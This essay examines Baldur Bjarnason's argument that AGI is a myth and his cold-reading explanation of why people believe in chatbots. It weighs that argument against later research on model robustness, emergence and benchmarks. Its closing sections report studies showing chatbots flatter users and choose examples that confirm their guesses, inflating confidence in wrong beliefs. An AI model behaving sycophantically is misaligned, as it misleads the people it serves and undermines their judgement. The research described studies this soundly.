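# Baldur Bjarnason on AGI risk and the AI safety movement

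## Who is Baldur Bjarnason, and what has he written about AGI?

Baldur Bjarnason is an Icelandic web developer and writer who lives in Hveragerði, in southern Iceland. He wrote *The Intelligence Illusion* (2023), a self-published book on what can go wrong when companies adopt generative AI. In the book and related essays, he argues that artificial general intelligence is a myth, and that people believe in it because fluent machine text gives them the impression of a mind. He wrote most of this for managers and programmers deciding whether to use a product, which explains much of what he covers and leaves out.

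Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a hypothetical AI able to solve problems across all domains about as well as people can. The current argument about AGI centres on large language models (LLMs), such as those that run ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually trained further to converse or carry out tasks. Some people expect LLMs or their successors to reach AGI, and some of them fear the result. Their gravest worry is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the worry is about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, since a very capable system with the wrong goal might be hard to stop. The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, organisations and campaigners who work to prevent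 severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control.

A different group, the AI ethics critics, focuses on the harms done by existing AI systems and the companies behind them. Its best-known members are the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. The two groups argued publicly in the spring of 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. According to Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, experts soon objected that several of the letter's backers subscribed to longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to the far future. Bjarnason's book came out about five weeks after the letter.

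### From interactive media to generative models

Bjarnason's family had worked in television, radio and publishing, and he recalls in *Interview with Baldur Bjarnason on writing, AI and media* that around 1999 he had to choose between following them and betting on the web. He chose the web. In *All Writing*, his website's feed, he describes with some relish how by late 2000 he was studying for a master's degree in interactive media and spending his evenings with other students in a Bristol arts centre. He went on to complete a doctorate. He never had a formal education in computer science, and learned to code because using the web well as a medium seemed to require it.

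His later jobs mostly combined technology with publishing or education. He worked on ebook formats, the internals of PDF files, and experimental projects for grant-funded non-profits, and spent some time at the London crowdfunding publisher Unbound. His first non-fiction book, *Out of the Software Crisis*, is about why software projects fail. He wrote it while ill with long COVID, drafting chapters on days when his mind was clear and editing on days when it was foggy. Its main idea comes from systems thinking, which explains results more by an organisation's structure than by its tools or staff. On this view, a team that buys a new method or new software usually finds that little has changed, because the organisation around the team is still causing the same problems.

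He brought that habit to AI. He was already studying the state of machine learning for a project when GitHub, the code-hosting company, announced Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers as they type. According to the interview, he began the research as an optimist, with his own ideas for using machine learning to find bugs. In his opinion, Copilot was built on the myth of the programmer who produces ten times as much code as anyone else, with little thought for design or for the people who would use the result. He then read more widely on LLMs and on diffusion models, which generate images, and was horrified by the gap between the promises and the output.

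Bjarnason told the interviewer that he could speak with authority on business use but not on ethics or environmental effects, which he said Bender, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the writer Dan McQuillan were covering better. His case against AGI falls between these, because it draws on studies of animal minds and machine-learning papers, two fields in which he is a well-read outsider. The strength of that case therefore depends on the research he cites and how well he uses it, not on his credentials.

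His business advice, however, does not depend on AGI being a myth, and even someone convinced that AGI will arrive in five years could accept every step of it. In the book he sorts managers into true believers, true sceptics and sceptical believers, who suspect that the technology has some value but less than its makers promise. He thinks the sceptical believers run the greatest risk. If generative AI is a real revolution, he reasons, the early products will quickly go out of date and fraud will be widespread. If it only looks like a revolution, much the same will happen on a smaller scale. A rational believer would therefore experiment with it but keep it away from the core of the business, and a rational sceptic would avoid it. The sceptical believer adopts it early in a few departments, thinking that this limits the exposure, and ends up relying on something that nobody in the firm understands.

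### The writings of 2023

The first edition of *The Intelligence Illusion*, subtitled "A practical guide to the business risks of Generative AI", was published on 27 April 2023, according to the book-cataloguing site Rambling Readers' *The Intelligence Illusion* (2023). Its tone was more wary than hostile. In a line from the afterword that he quotes in *Why I wrote The Intelligence Illusion*, Bjarnason said he had never encountered such a gap between the potential he saw in a technology and his trust in its makers. He concluded that buyers should do their own research and not rely on vendors' statements.

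On 2 May 2023, Bjarnason put part of the book online as *Artificial General Intelligence and the bird brains of Silicon Valley*, his main text on AGI. Adapted from the second and third chapters, it argues that LLMs lack even the general reasoning of a bumblebee. In one note that day he called the 4,700-word extract "probably the most important part" of the book, and in another he described belief in the AGI myth as the biggest risk of generative AI (Bjarnason, 2023). He meant that the belief spoils a person's judgement about what the software can do, and so leads to bad decisions at work. People in the AI safety movement who call AGI a great risk are instead talking about what such a system might do to the world.

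Bjarnason also made a set of summary cards from the research. One of them, *Artificial General Intelligence*, defines AGI as "a theoretical AI capable of adaptive and robust general-purpose problem-solving". A system that scores well on an exam but fails when someone rewords the questions would not be adaptive or robust enough to qualify, however many subjects the exam covered. On the same card, Bjarnason grants that nobody in the industry claims AGI already exists. He objects to the prediction that it soon might, for which he finds no reliable evidence.

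He does not keep to this definition. In the bird-brains essay he writes as though the companies were all but claiming to have created a new form of life. His next long essay on the subject, "The LLMentalist Effect", which he announced on 4 July 2023, explains the apparent intelligence of chatbots by comparing them to a psychic's con. It describes AGI as the idea that these technologies might lead to "self-aware and self-improving reasoning systems". With the summary card's definition, that makes three different meanings of AGI. Software could solve unfamiliar problems robustly without being aware of anything, and it could improve its successors without being alive. Evidence against machine consciousness therefore does little to show that the AGI of the summary card is out of reach. The AI safety movement's fears also mostly concern what a system can do and what it aims at, and do not require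 it to be conscious.

The LLMentalist essay found readers well beyond web development. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, came across it a year later. He called it "a fantastic analysis" in *LLMs aren't very bright. Why are so many people fooled?* and described Bjarnason as a software engineer, website designer and "lucid author". John Warner, who writes on AI and education, says he cites Bjarnason's idea of the illusion in nearly every talk he gives on AI. Both men were already sceptics, so their praise is evidence of the essay's influence among critics of AI but only weak evidence for its theory.

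Two short notes from later in the year show his mood turning. On 3 October 2023, he mentioned having written that making or using generative models is, other things being equal, "a dick move", a phrase he reused in the title of a later note. On 31 December, Bjarnason (2023) complained that people were so impressed by the way LLMs handle language that they assumed the models must be great for something. He called the idea that the models would create more value than they cost or destroy "a completely unproven hypothesis" and wrote that the early data did not look promising.

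AGI is a small part of Bjarnason's writing on AI. The other essays he lists for his newsletter cover topics such as code assistants, the manipulation of ChatGPT's training data, unsafe prompts and the European Union's AI Act. *Writing in Artificial Intelligence*, his index of AI posts, includes entries from the first half of 2024 on the economics of the AI bubble, profit margins, machine-made "slop" and the market for web developers.

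Bjarnason has written very little about the AI safety movement itself. No known post of his mentions the pause letter, effective altruism (the philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work), or the dispute of November 2023 in which OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. The closest he comes is a passage in *The Intelligence Illusion*, quoted on the book's sales page, that accuses "doomsday" critics from inside the AI industry of taking the vendors' marketing at face value. He also discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rank a model's answers and the rankings guide its further training. Alignment researchers helped develop the method to make systems do what people want, but Bjarnason's LLMentalist essay treats it as the step by which vendors turn a raw model into a convincing talker,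 and does not discuss the alignment problem.

### The second edition and the posts of 2026

The second edition appeared at the end of November 2024. In *Links (29 November 2024)*, Bjarnason (2024) apologised for a gap in his blogging, which he put down to preparing the release, and pointed readers to a Black Friday launch discount. The subtitle had changed to "Why generative models are bad for business", though the 2025 sale notice, *The Intelligence Illusion* (Bjarnason, 2025), has the new subtitle in its headline and the old one a few lines further down. The new edition runs to 290 pages and about 42,000 words, 40% more than the first, with 38 pages of references. It includes a chapter titled "AI and the bird brains of Silicon Valley".

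Bjarnason explained on the social network Mastodon that he had long resisted writing a second edition of *The Intelligence Illusion*, his guide to the risks of generative models, because the risks were the same as when he began the first. But everything around them had changed. He thought tech companies cared less than before about the harm their products did and had become a political project. He also withdrew the little optimism the first edition had expressed about the future of generative models, calling it "completely unwarranted", and said he wanted to make plain that such models could never be good for business. When the hardcover came out in 2025, he added in *The print edition of The Intelligence Illusion is available for order* that the flaws were fundamental to the design, and that only the invention of something completely new could have made the technology productive for companies.

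In early 2026, a reader of the book emailed Bjarnason to ask whether his views on LLMs had hardened since he wrote it. He replied in *Have I hardened against LLMs?* (Bjarnason, 2026), published on 9 February, that his views on the technology were roughly the same as when the first edition came out: the harm comprehensively outweighs the benefit, and the tools suit a few narrow uses, with care. The only kind he found worth having was speech transcription, and even there he warned against OpenAI's Whisper because it makes things up. However, his opinion of the tech industry, managers and influential programmers had hardened. He compared his experience to writing a sober report on lead paint that listed child poisoning among its many drawbacks and a doubtful 5% saving among its few advantages, then watching readers ask how to get the 5%.

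His account of himself accurately describes the faults he sees in LLMs but understates his expectations of them. In 2023 he saw great potential in the technology, and near the end of the bird-brains essay he looked forward to finding "safe and productive uses" for it. By April 2024 he was saying in a headline that people should not use LLMs, with very few exceptions, and by that November he had ruled out their ever having a good business use. He listed much the same defects throughout, but lost hope that someone would fix them.

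The February post contains nothing about AGI. Bjarnason probably still considers it a myth, since he continues to sell the second edition and writes that the technology's basic problems are what they were four years earlier. Two of his later 2026 essays are about the software industry. In March he argued that programmers disagree about LLMs because they already disagreed about their industry. Those who thought it was healthy welcome a machine that speeds it up, while those who thought it was in crisis expect a catastrophe. In May he wrote that the American tech companies had built their business on the political power of the United States, which he believes is ending, and that AI depends on that power more than any other technology does. In the same essay he wrote that his own work on AI had dealt with what LLMs do to productivity and quality, how they affect the thinking of the people who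 use them, and whether they work for business. He did not list AGI, although three years earlier he had called his extract on it probably the most important part of the book.

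## Why does he call AGI a myth, and does the argument hold?

The bird-brains essay of May 2023 is still Bjarnason's fullest argument against AGI. He opens it with praise for real birds, which often beat mammals with larger brains at solving problems, because they pack many neurons into a small space and arrange them differently. AI companies hope for something similar: a mind that does what a human mind does, built in another way. Bjarnason thinks they have built nothing of the sort. Without the jokes about zombie parrots, his reasoning goes roughly like this:

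1. Text has no intelligence in it. Readers reconstruct a meaning from their own memory and imagination, so when ChatGPT seems intelligent, the intelligence is the reader's.
2. An LLM models how tokens (words and pieces of words) tend to occur together. It stays the same however much people use it, whereas an animal learns by trial and error and its nervous system never stops changing.
3. Enough of these correlations can imitate reasoning, but the imitation breaks when someone rewords the prompt.
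4. Real reasoning comes with an animal's whole body, including its hormones and senses. Even insects have it. It does not appear once a network gets big enough, so bigger LLMs will not acquire it.
5. Companies that say they are close to AGI are making an extraordinary claim while withholding the data that would let others check it, and they give "safety" as the reason. Nobody should take their word for it.

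Step 4 is the one that deals most directly with future models, so the word "myth" depends heavily on it.

### The author, the reader and the parrot

Bjarnason illustrates the first step with a detective novel. He writes that Agatha Christie's ghost does not inhabit *Murder on the Orient Express*, and that readers create the presence they feel. That seems a fair account of reading. But Christie worked out the plot before anyone opened the book, and the dispute about chatbots is over whether anything comparable happens before their text appears on the screen. Studying readers cannot settle that and can only show that fluent prose is poor evidence of thought, which is a useful warning but much less than he needs to show.

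To fill the gap, he relies on a passage from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Shmargaret Shmitchell, which he quotes at the start of his essay. The passage describes a language model as stitching together bits of language from its training data, based on probabilities of how they combine, "without any reference to meaning". Most of the paper is about other problems, such as the energy that ever larger models consume and the prejudices in text scraped from the web. The parrot passage explains why fluent output might mislead people. Bjarnason instead uses it as a premise about whether LLMs can lead to AGI.

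He also uses the phrase "stochastic parrots" a little loosely, describing them as engines that "just repeat phrases". A system that combines pieces of language by probability can produce sentences nobody has written before, and Bjarnason allows for this later in the essay, when he attributes the models' originality to "random combinations of historical thought".

He cites Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing Towards NLU* (2020) for the claim that LLMs do not know what anything means. Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects words to something outside language. But developers now also train models on images, and on whether their code runs or their answer to a problem is correct. Even someone who fully accepts the argument would have to ask how far it applies to these models.

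### Trial and error

Bjarnason is right that a conversation with a chatbot leaves the underlying model unchanged. This is evidence that the model fails the "adaptive" part of his definition of AGI, but it does not show that the model cannot reason. A person with severe amnesia who cannot form lasting memories may still be able to follow an argument.

His contrast between text statistics and trial and error has held up less well. In December 2025 the programmer Simon Willison posted an extract from a review of the year by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher (Willison 2025). In it, Karpathy describes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a training method that had become a major new stage that year. Developers give a model problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding puzzles, and reward the attempts that succeed. According to Karpathy, models trained this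 way develop strategies that look to humans like reasoning, including breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. He put "reasoning" in quotation marks, and Bjarnason could still deny that the models reason. But these models learn from the success and failure of their own attempts as well as from what people have written.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, covers some research that found structured computations inside trained models, including internal representations of arithmetic and circuits that process symbols in three stages. These findings are consistent with the idea that LLMs predict text. One good way to predict the end of a sum is to do the sum, and models can apparently learn to do that in training.

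### What happens when someone rewords the prompt

The claim that the models' reasoning is fragile is the most testable part of the essay, and in 2023 Bjarnason had good grounds for it. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) reports tests in which researchers asked models for the probability of various events, then reworded the questions and asked again. They counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on their scale. In one run, GPT-3.5 was strongly inconsistent on 41.3% of the paraphrase tests and GPT-4 on 17.3%. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 on a check of conditional probabilities, at 68.6% against 51.0%. But Bjarnason exaggerated when he wrote that the apparent reasoning breaks "as soon as you rephrase or reword your prompt", since GPT-4 showed no strong inconsistency on roughly five in six of the paraphrase tests.

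The 2026 models are far better, though still not dependable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with one original and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and closely related variants, the five averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Some of the weaker models did much worse. One scored 80 percentage points lower when it had to solve a family consistently than when retries counted.

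Some of the drop among the top models is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will answer four questions in a row correctly only about 89% of the time, even if the wording never changes. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, so the exam contains more questions that LLMs tend to get wrong than an ordinary set of easy questions would. 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, whereas Bjarnason was writing about the wording of text prompts.

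His claim therefore no longer describes the best models, which usually give the same answer when a question is reworded. However, they still fail to handle about one easy family in seven consistently, which could be reason enough for a manager not to leave a model running unattended. In his February 2026 post, Bjarnason listed "nondeterministic behaviour" among the faults that he said make the technology unusable for modern management. The exam supports his claim about the behaviour, but not necessarily his conclusion that the technology is unusable.

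### Can a model produce anything new?

Bjarnason compares LLMs to water running along channels that human culture has cut over centuries. He writes that they flood the landscape where there is no channel. A theorem that nobody has proved is a nearly ideal example of a missing channel.

In their introduction, Kelly and colleagues mention two recent results of this kind. One is AI-assisted and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The other, which they describe only as reported, is a formalisation in Lean 4 of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Lean is a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check that each step follows from the previous ones.

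These results are a serious problem for the essay. Bjarnason wrote that when ChatGPT shows intelligence, "that comes from us", meaning the readers. But the checker contributes no memories or imagination. It only accepts or rejects the proof. Random combination couldn't plausibly produce a long proof either, because a single wrong step makes it fail. Bjarnason could reply that the models recombine existing ideas, guided by their training, and that people helped. Both may well be true, but much of human mathematics is also done by recombining existing ideas with help from other people.

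Such results are weak evidence of reliability, though, because a mathematician can discard ninety-nine failed attempts and keep the one that passes the checker. Someone using a model to summarise medical records usually has no checker, so a model can make progress on a famous problem and still be a poor choice for routine office work.

### The bumblebee's half a million neurons

Step 4 of the essay compares GPT models with a bumblebee. Bjarnason cites Wikipedia's list of animals by number of neurons for the bee's roughly 500,000 neurons and for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. Some estimates gave GPT-4 a trillion parameters. These parameter counts are 350,000 and 2 million times the bee's neuron count. Bjarnason concludes that ChatGPT running on GPT-4 is "easily a million times more complex" than the bee's network, yet only the bee can reason, solve puzzles and pass the solutions on to other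 bees.

The division compares the wrong things. He describes a parameter as "what passes for a 'neuron'" in a digital network, but most parameters are weights, numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. The closest thing to a weight in a brain is a synapse, a connection between two neurons. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, or roughly 360 synapses per neuron. If a bumblebee has about as many synapses per neuron, its brain has about 180 million synapses.

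| What to count | Number | GPT-3's 175 billion parameters are larger by | A trillion parameters are larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumblebee neurons (Bjarnason's method) | 500,000 | 350,000 times | 2,000,000 times |
| Bumblebee synapses (estimated from the fly) | 180 million | about 1,000 times | about 5,600 times |
| Fruit fly synapses (counted) | 50 million | 3,500 times | 20,000 times |

The bumblebee estimate is rough, and a synapse may well do more than a weight, which would narrow the gap further. Still, a thousandfold difference is large, and Bjarnason's point that size alone does not produce reasoning still holds after the correction.

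But it is hard to see what else the comparison proves. On his summary card, Bjarnason writes that the bee has more general-purpose intelligence than ChatGPT "because the AI has none". If so, any bee has more, whatever the ratio. The numbers only make the contrast more striking for someone who already agrees that LLMs cannot reason. He also assumes that a bee and a chatbot belong on one scale of intelligence, but it is not obvious how to rank a bee that finds its way around a meadow against GPT-4, which writes passable legal prose. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, discusses this assumption and notes that predictions of an "intelligence explosion" sometimes depend on it too.

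Bjarnason's argument about bodies has a similar weakness. Every reasoner we knew of until recently had a metabolism and hormones, but that does not show that reasoning needs them. His opening example is awkward for him, since he admires birds because a differently built brain gives them similar abilities. He could answer that birds and mammals share neurons and body chemistry, but that would only be a reason to expect less from software, not to rule out that it could reason.

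### Does ability emerge with size?

Bjarnason says it is science fiction to think that intelligence emerges in a sufficiently complex network. If he means a network waking up at a certain size, few researchers would disagree with him. But machine-learning researchers usually mean something narrower by emergence. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined emergent abilities as those that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

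In a footnote, Bjarnason suggests that even these "might basically be benchmarking artefacts". He cites *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, published the month before. They argued that sudden jumps come from the choice of scoring method. Suppose a model must produce ten tokens in a row and scores nothing unless all ten are right. If it gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of scoring is *p*¹⁰. At *p* = 0.8 that is about 11%, and at *p* = 0.95 about 60%, so steady improvement on single tokens produces a sharp rise in the score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, gives the same explanation and notes that the underlying measures follow a smooth, predictable curve.

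Later work has not established that emergent abilities are a mirage. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers scored partly trained models on two multiple-choice exams, using ordinary accuracy and two continuous measures: the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which averages the squared errors in its probabilities. All three improved sharply once the model's pre-training loss, its error in predicting text, fell below a certain threshold. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that a continuous measure does not resolve the question by itself, because researchers still have to decide what score counts as mastering a task.

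The outcome of this dispute hardly matters to Bjarnason's argument. Schaeffer and his co-authors found that the abilities grow smoothly, not that they were missing. Smooth growth would make the effects of scale easier to predict, which if anything weakens the claim that scale leads nowhere. Bjarnason himself describes animal reasoning as increasing "unevenly, and fitfully" with the number of neurons. He may be right that LLMs cannot gain reasoning through scale in the same way, but the mirage paper is not evidence for that.

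### Secrecy and benchmarks

The last step of the argument was fair when he wrote it. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so outsiders could not tell whether the model had already seen the questions on the exams it was passing. Bjarnason compared the talk of AGI to the announcement of cold fusion, a supposed discovery of room-temperature fusion that promised limitless energy on little evidence. The comparison has not held up well, because anyone with an account can test an LLM, and anyone with a copy of a Lean proof can run the checker without knowing the training data or trusting the company.

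He was also right that a high score on a law exam does not make a lawyer. But he also calls benchmarks "theatrics" that have no bearing on general intelligence. This fits badly with his own evidence, since the paper he cites for ChatGPT's fragility tested its consistency, and the bumblebees were solving a puzzle set by researchers. If a test can show that reasoning is missing, a better test should be able to give some evidence that it is present.

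### Three claims and their best defence

Much of the essay's force comes from conflating claims that have held up very differently. The models of 2023 were not AGI, and hardly anyone said they were, as he acknowledged on his card. His claim that no benchmark could provide evidence of general intelligence was never well supported.

The remaining claim is that LLMs cannot lead to AGI. Bjarnason put it most plainly in a September 2023 note, *Elegant and powerful new result that seriously undermines large language models* (Bjarnason, 2023), where he wrote that they "are not on the path to AGI" and called them "extremely limited correlation and text synthesis machines". He was reacting to a headline about one more weakness in the models, but to justify "cannot" he would need a weakness that further training cannot remove. The fragility he relied on has shrunk a great deal in three years, and the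 verified mathematics is beyond anything his essay would lead a reader to expect. Still, nobody has refuted the claim outright, because the best models fall short of "robust". He might also say that a system trained by trial and error and connected to other software is no longer just an LLM. That could save the claim, but it would also make it irrelevant to the products that companies now sell.

The best recent defence of something like his position concedes most of this. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026), published in February, replies to a *Nature* commentary which declared that AGI had arrived. The commentary asked for breadth across many domains and strong performance within them, judged by the standard we apply to people and not by perfection. Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, grants that LLMs are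 useful and that code which runs is working code. But he objects that engineers optimise these systems to produce the outward signs of thought, so treating those signs as proof of thought is circular. He would say that a model which passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, and he asks how well it would have to function to behave as if it had felt a police baton in its back.

This argument is strong where the only test is whether the output convinces a person, as with advice or consolation. It is much weaker for a proof, because a proof that passes the checker is valid whatever the machine was optimised to imitate. The argument is also slightly off the subject, since Bjarnason's card defines AGI by adaptive and robust problem-solving, not by thought. On that definition, the exam's consistency scores support him better than any argument about what thinking is, although they will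 no longer support him if the models keep improving.

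## How does he explain why people believe in AGI and fear it?

Bjarnason thinks LLMs have no intelligence, and his first explanation for why so many of their users disagree is anthropomorphism, the habit of reasoning about an animal or object as if it were a person. In the bird-brains essay, he borrows a 2007 theory by the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, which names three factors behind the habit. The first is understanding. When we don't know how something works, we fall back on the kind of mind we know best. The second is motivation. We want to deal effectively with the things around us, and the less we can predict or control them, the more we treat them as people. The third is sociality, the need for company, which grows with isolation. He argues that a chatbot at work triggers all three. Few employees know what makes it so fluent, they need to use it well,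 and they talk to it in the same sort of text window they use to talk to colleagues.

He adds that the myth of AGI "supercharges" the effect because it implies that a person is the right model for how the software behaves. This is plausible for the first factor, but believing in AGI doesn't make anyone lonelier. His explanation also fits the AI safety movement poorly, since the movement usually worries about a system whose goals are alien to ours. Bjarnason partly recognizes this, because the same essay calls the idea of AGI "a belief in aliens".

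### The psychic and the chatbot

The LLMentalist essay, which followed two months later, proposes a more specific mechanism. Bjarnason had noticed that AI enthusiasts, with their mixture of awe and dread, sounded like people who had just been to a psychic. Psychics who con their clients use cold reading, a technique of making safe guesses and building on the client's reactions. He matches its stages with what happens in a chat:

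| Stage | The psychic | The chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Most sceptics stay at home | People who doubt AI seldom become regular users |
| Scene | Dim lights, and a reminder that spirits can be hard to hear | Hype about AGI, and a reminder that it is early days and models "hallucinate" |
| First contact | The psychic tries a statement on a whole row until someone reacts | The user types a prompt. Most take the answer and leave, but some start a conversation |
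| Test | The person who reacted finds that the next questions fit too | The user takes a statistically likely continuation for a considered reply |
| Loop | The psychic keeps guessing, using each answer to improve the next guess | The user keeps asking, and does the work of finding intelligence in the replies |
| Conversion | The client goes home believing in the psychic's powers | The user comes away believing that the chatbot can reason |

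Both halves of the table depend on subjective validation, the tendency to judge a statement accurate because it feels personally relevant. Psychics exploit it with Forer statements, named after the psychologist Bertram Forer. In the late 1940s, he gave every student in a class the same personality sketch, and they thought it described them well. One of Bjarnason's examples is "you tend to be hard on yourself", which most people will accept as a description of themselves in particular. Psychics also use the vanishing negative, a question such as "you don't play the piano?" that lets them claim to have known the answer whether it is yes or no.

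Bjarnason thinks AI companies automated this through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use people's rankings of a chatbot's answers to train a second model, the reward model, and then adjust the chatbot to produce answers the reward model scores highly. A ranking records which answer someone preferred, but not which sentences were false. The raters are mostly low-paid, rarely know the subject and have little time to check facts, so Bjarnason infers that they go by tone and sentence structure. The reward model therefore learns what accurate text sounds like, and the chatbot learns to imitate it. This is a reasonable guess about incentives, but he gives no figures for how often chatbots produce Forer statements.

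In 2023 Bjarnason was sure that nobody had planned the illusion, which he thought was too clever for a tech industry that "just isn't that good at software". He compared AI developers to an astrologer who believed in his own readings until a client was delighted with a horoscope he had cast completely wrong. In 2026, however, he recalled that his original research had uncovered a technology that "seemingly deliberately" played on anthropomorphism. He presented this as part of a largely unchanged view of the technology, but it is nearly the opposite of what he wrote in 2023.

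### Alarm as a symptom

In the last stage of the con, Bjarnason says, the believers become evangelists. They develop ever more convoluted theories, dismiss any field of research that contradicts them, and insist that what they believe in is real and, often, that it is dangerous. In his account, intelligence doesn't protect people from the con, because someone who feels too clever to fall for a trick will use that cleverness to work out how the psychic's powers might be genuine. A more modest sceptic calls it a neat trick and moves on.

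He does not apply this argument to the AI safety movement by name, but it implies that a brilliant researcher's alarm is not evidence of danger. If the illusion works best on clever people who want to believe, we would expect it to produce such warnings.

Bjarnason also compares belief in AGI to religion. In *Sam Altman Says He Intends to Replace Normal People With AI*, a short note of 30 September 2023, he wrote that "AGI is a religion and it isn't one of the lovey-dovey ones". His earlier bird-brains essay referred to a "pseudo-religious belief" and likened the companies building ever larger models to "a cult of monks boiling the oceans" to hear the name of God. This is a fair enough description of the mood in parts of the industry. Even the programmer Sean Goedecke, who defends the sincerity of people who fear AI, uses similar language in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*.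 He says that on one popular view, a researcher who thinks he can build an aligned AI should work day and night to "manifest God", for fear that someone else has already manifested the Devil.

If alarm is treated as a symptom, nothing a believer says can count against the theory, which holds that ordinary believers have fallen for a trick and clever ones are rationalising. The theory also applies to its own supporters, since people who want LLMs to be stupid will find the models' mistakes especially memorable. Marcus, who had long been baffled that people took LLMs so seriously, called the essay "both damning and correct" and concluded that people who believe in LLMs "have played themselves". He may be right, but he offered no test of the theory.

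### What happens in experiments

Researchers have since tested several parts of the account, though not with Bjarnason's essay in mind. The evidence supports the stage-setting part fairly well. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 470 Americans who had no specialist knowledge of AI. They were randomly assigned to watch either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions. Everyone then rated on a seven-point scale how far LLMs possess each of 40 mental capacities, from remembering things to feeling tired. The companion group averaged 2.76, against 2.40 for the others, so a few minutes of hype can lead people to attribute more of a mind to the software.

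But the effect was small, and the ratings were already low. Across all groups, ratings averaged 1.75 for emotional capacities, which included having intentions and being self-aware, and 4.60 for cognitive ones such as reasoning. Bjarnason had written that the urge to see a fluent machine as near or fully human is "impossible to resist", but these participants seem to have resisted it easily. He could fairly reply that his theory is about enthusiasts deep in long conversations, and the study did not examine them separately.

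Two other results matter for his advice to businesses. People who saw the companion video trusted LLM outputs less than those who saw the tool video (4.31 against 4.77), although he would expect believing that an LLM has a mind to make people more credulous. But in a follow-up with 604 people nine months later, those who saw LLMs presented as machines were less likely to go along with self-contradictory answers. That supports his claim that an accurate mental model helps people use the software sensibly.

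Most of the relevant research is about sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with and flatter their users. It is the closest thing to the validation loop that anyone has measured. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than other answers and had more trust in the competence and integrity of the model that gave them. If the raters in RLHF have similar tastes, training will reward flattery, much as Bjarnason suspected.

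Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied how such a chatbot affects a user's beliefs. They gave 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to find the rule behind it, which was that all the numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right, from 0 to 100. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence. Someone who guesses "increases by two" and then sees 8-10-12 will feel vindicated and learn nothing, whereas 2-8-14 would show that the guess was wrong.

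With the ordinary chatbot, only 5.9% of participants found the rule, and confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points. When the sequences came from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% found it and confidence fell by 56.8 points. Participants using a chatbot told to confirm their guesses did about as badly as those using the ordinary one, with 8.4% finding the rule. More people dropped out of the random condition before giving a final rating, which makes the gap in confidence less certain, though it is very large.

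Batista and Griffiths also showed mathematically that this can happen to a perfectly rational person. Suppose that the user has seen some data *d*₀ and picks a hypothesis *h*\* with the probability that the data give it. The chatbot then chooses its next example, *d*₁, from those that *h*\* would produce, and the user mistakes it for independent evidence. If we average over all the hypotheses the user might have picked and all the examples that might follow, the new belief in any hypothesis *h* is the same as the old one:

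E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

A large group of such users therefore gets no closer to the truth, but each user keeps seeing examples that fit their first guess and becomes surer of it.

This explains the loop better than Bjarnason does, because it doesn't require a user who is eager to believe. It also attributes the problem to the choice of evidence rather than the tone of the answers. When the chatbot was instructed to praise people enthusiastically, but not told which sequences to choose, 11.8% of users found the rule, which was no worse than with the ordinary version. Batista and Griffiths list RLHF as only one of several possible causes. A model may also treat a request for help as a request for confirmation, or favour examples that fit the story so far.

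Users can resist flattery to some extent, though. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic bots as more sycophantic by 2.32 standard deviations, a very large difference in psychology. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings of the chatbot's warmth mostly fell once its validation became excessive. People do not much like the opposite either. In the user study in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an "objective" persona scored 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the most sycophantic one, but the ordinary chatbot had the highest average scores for trust and satisfaction.

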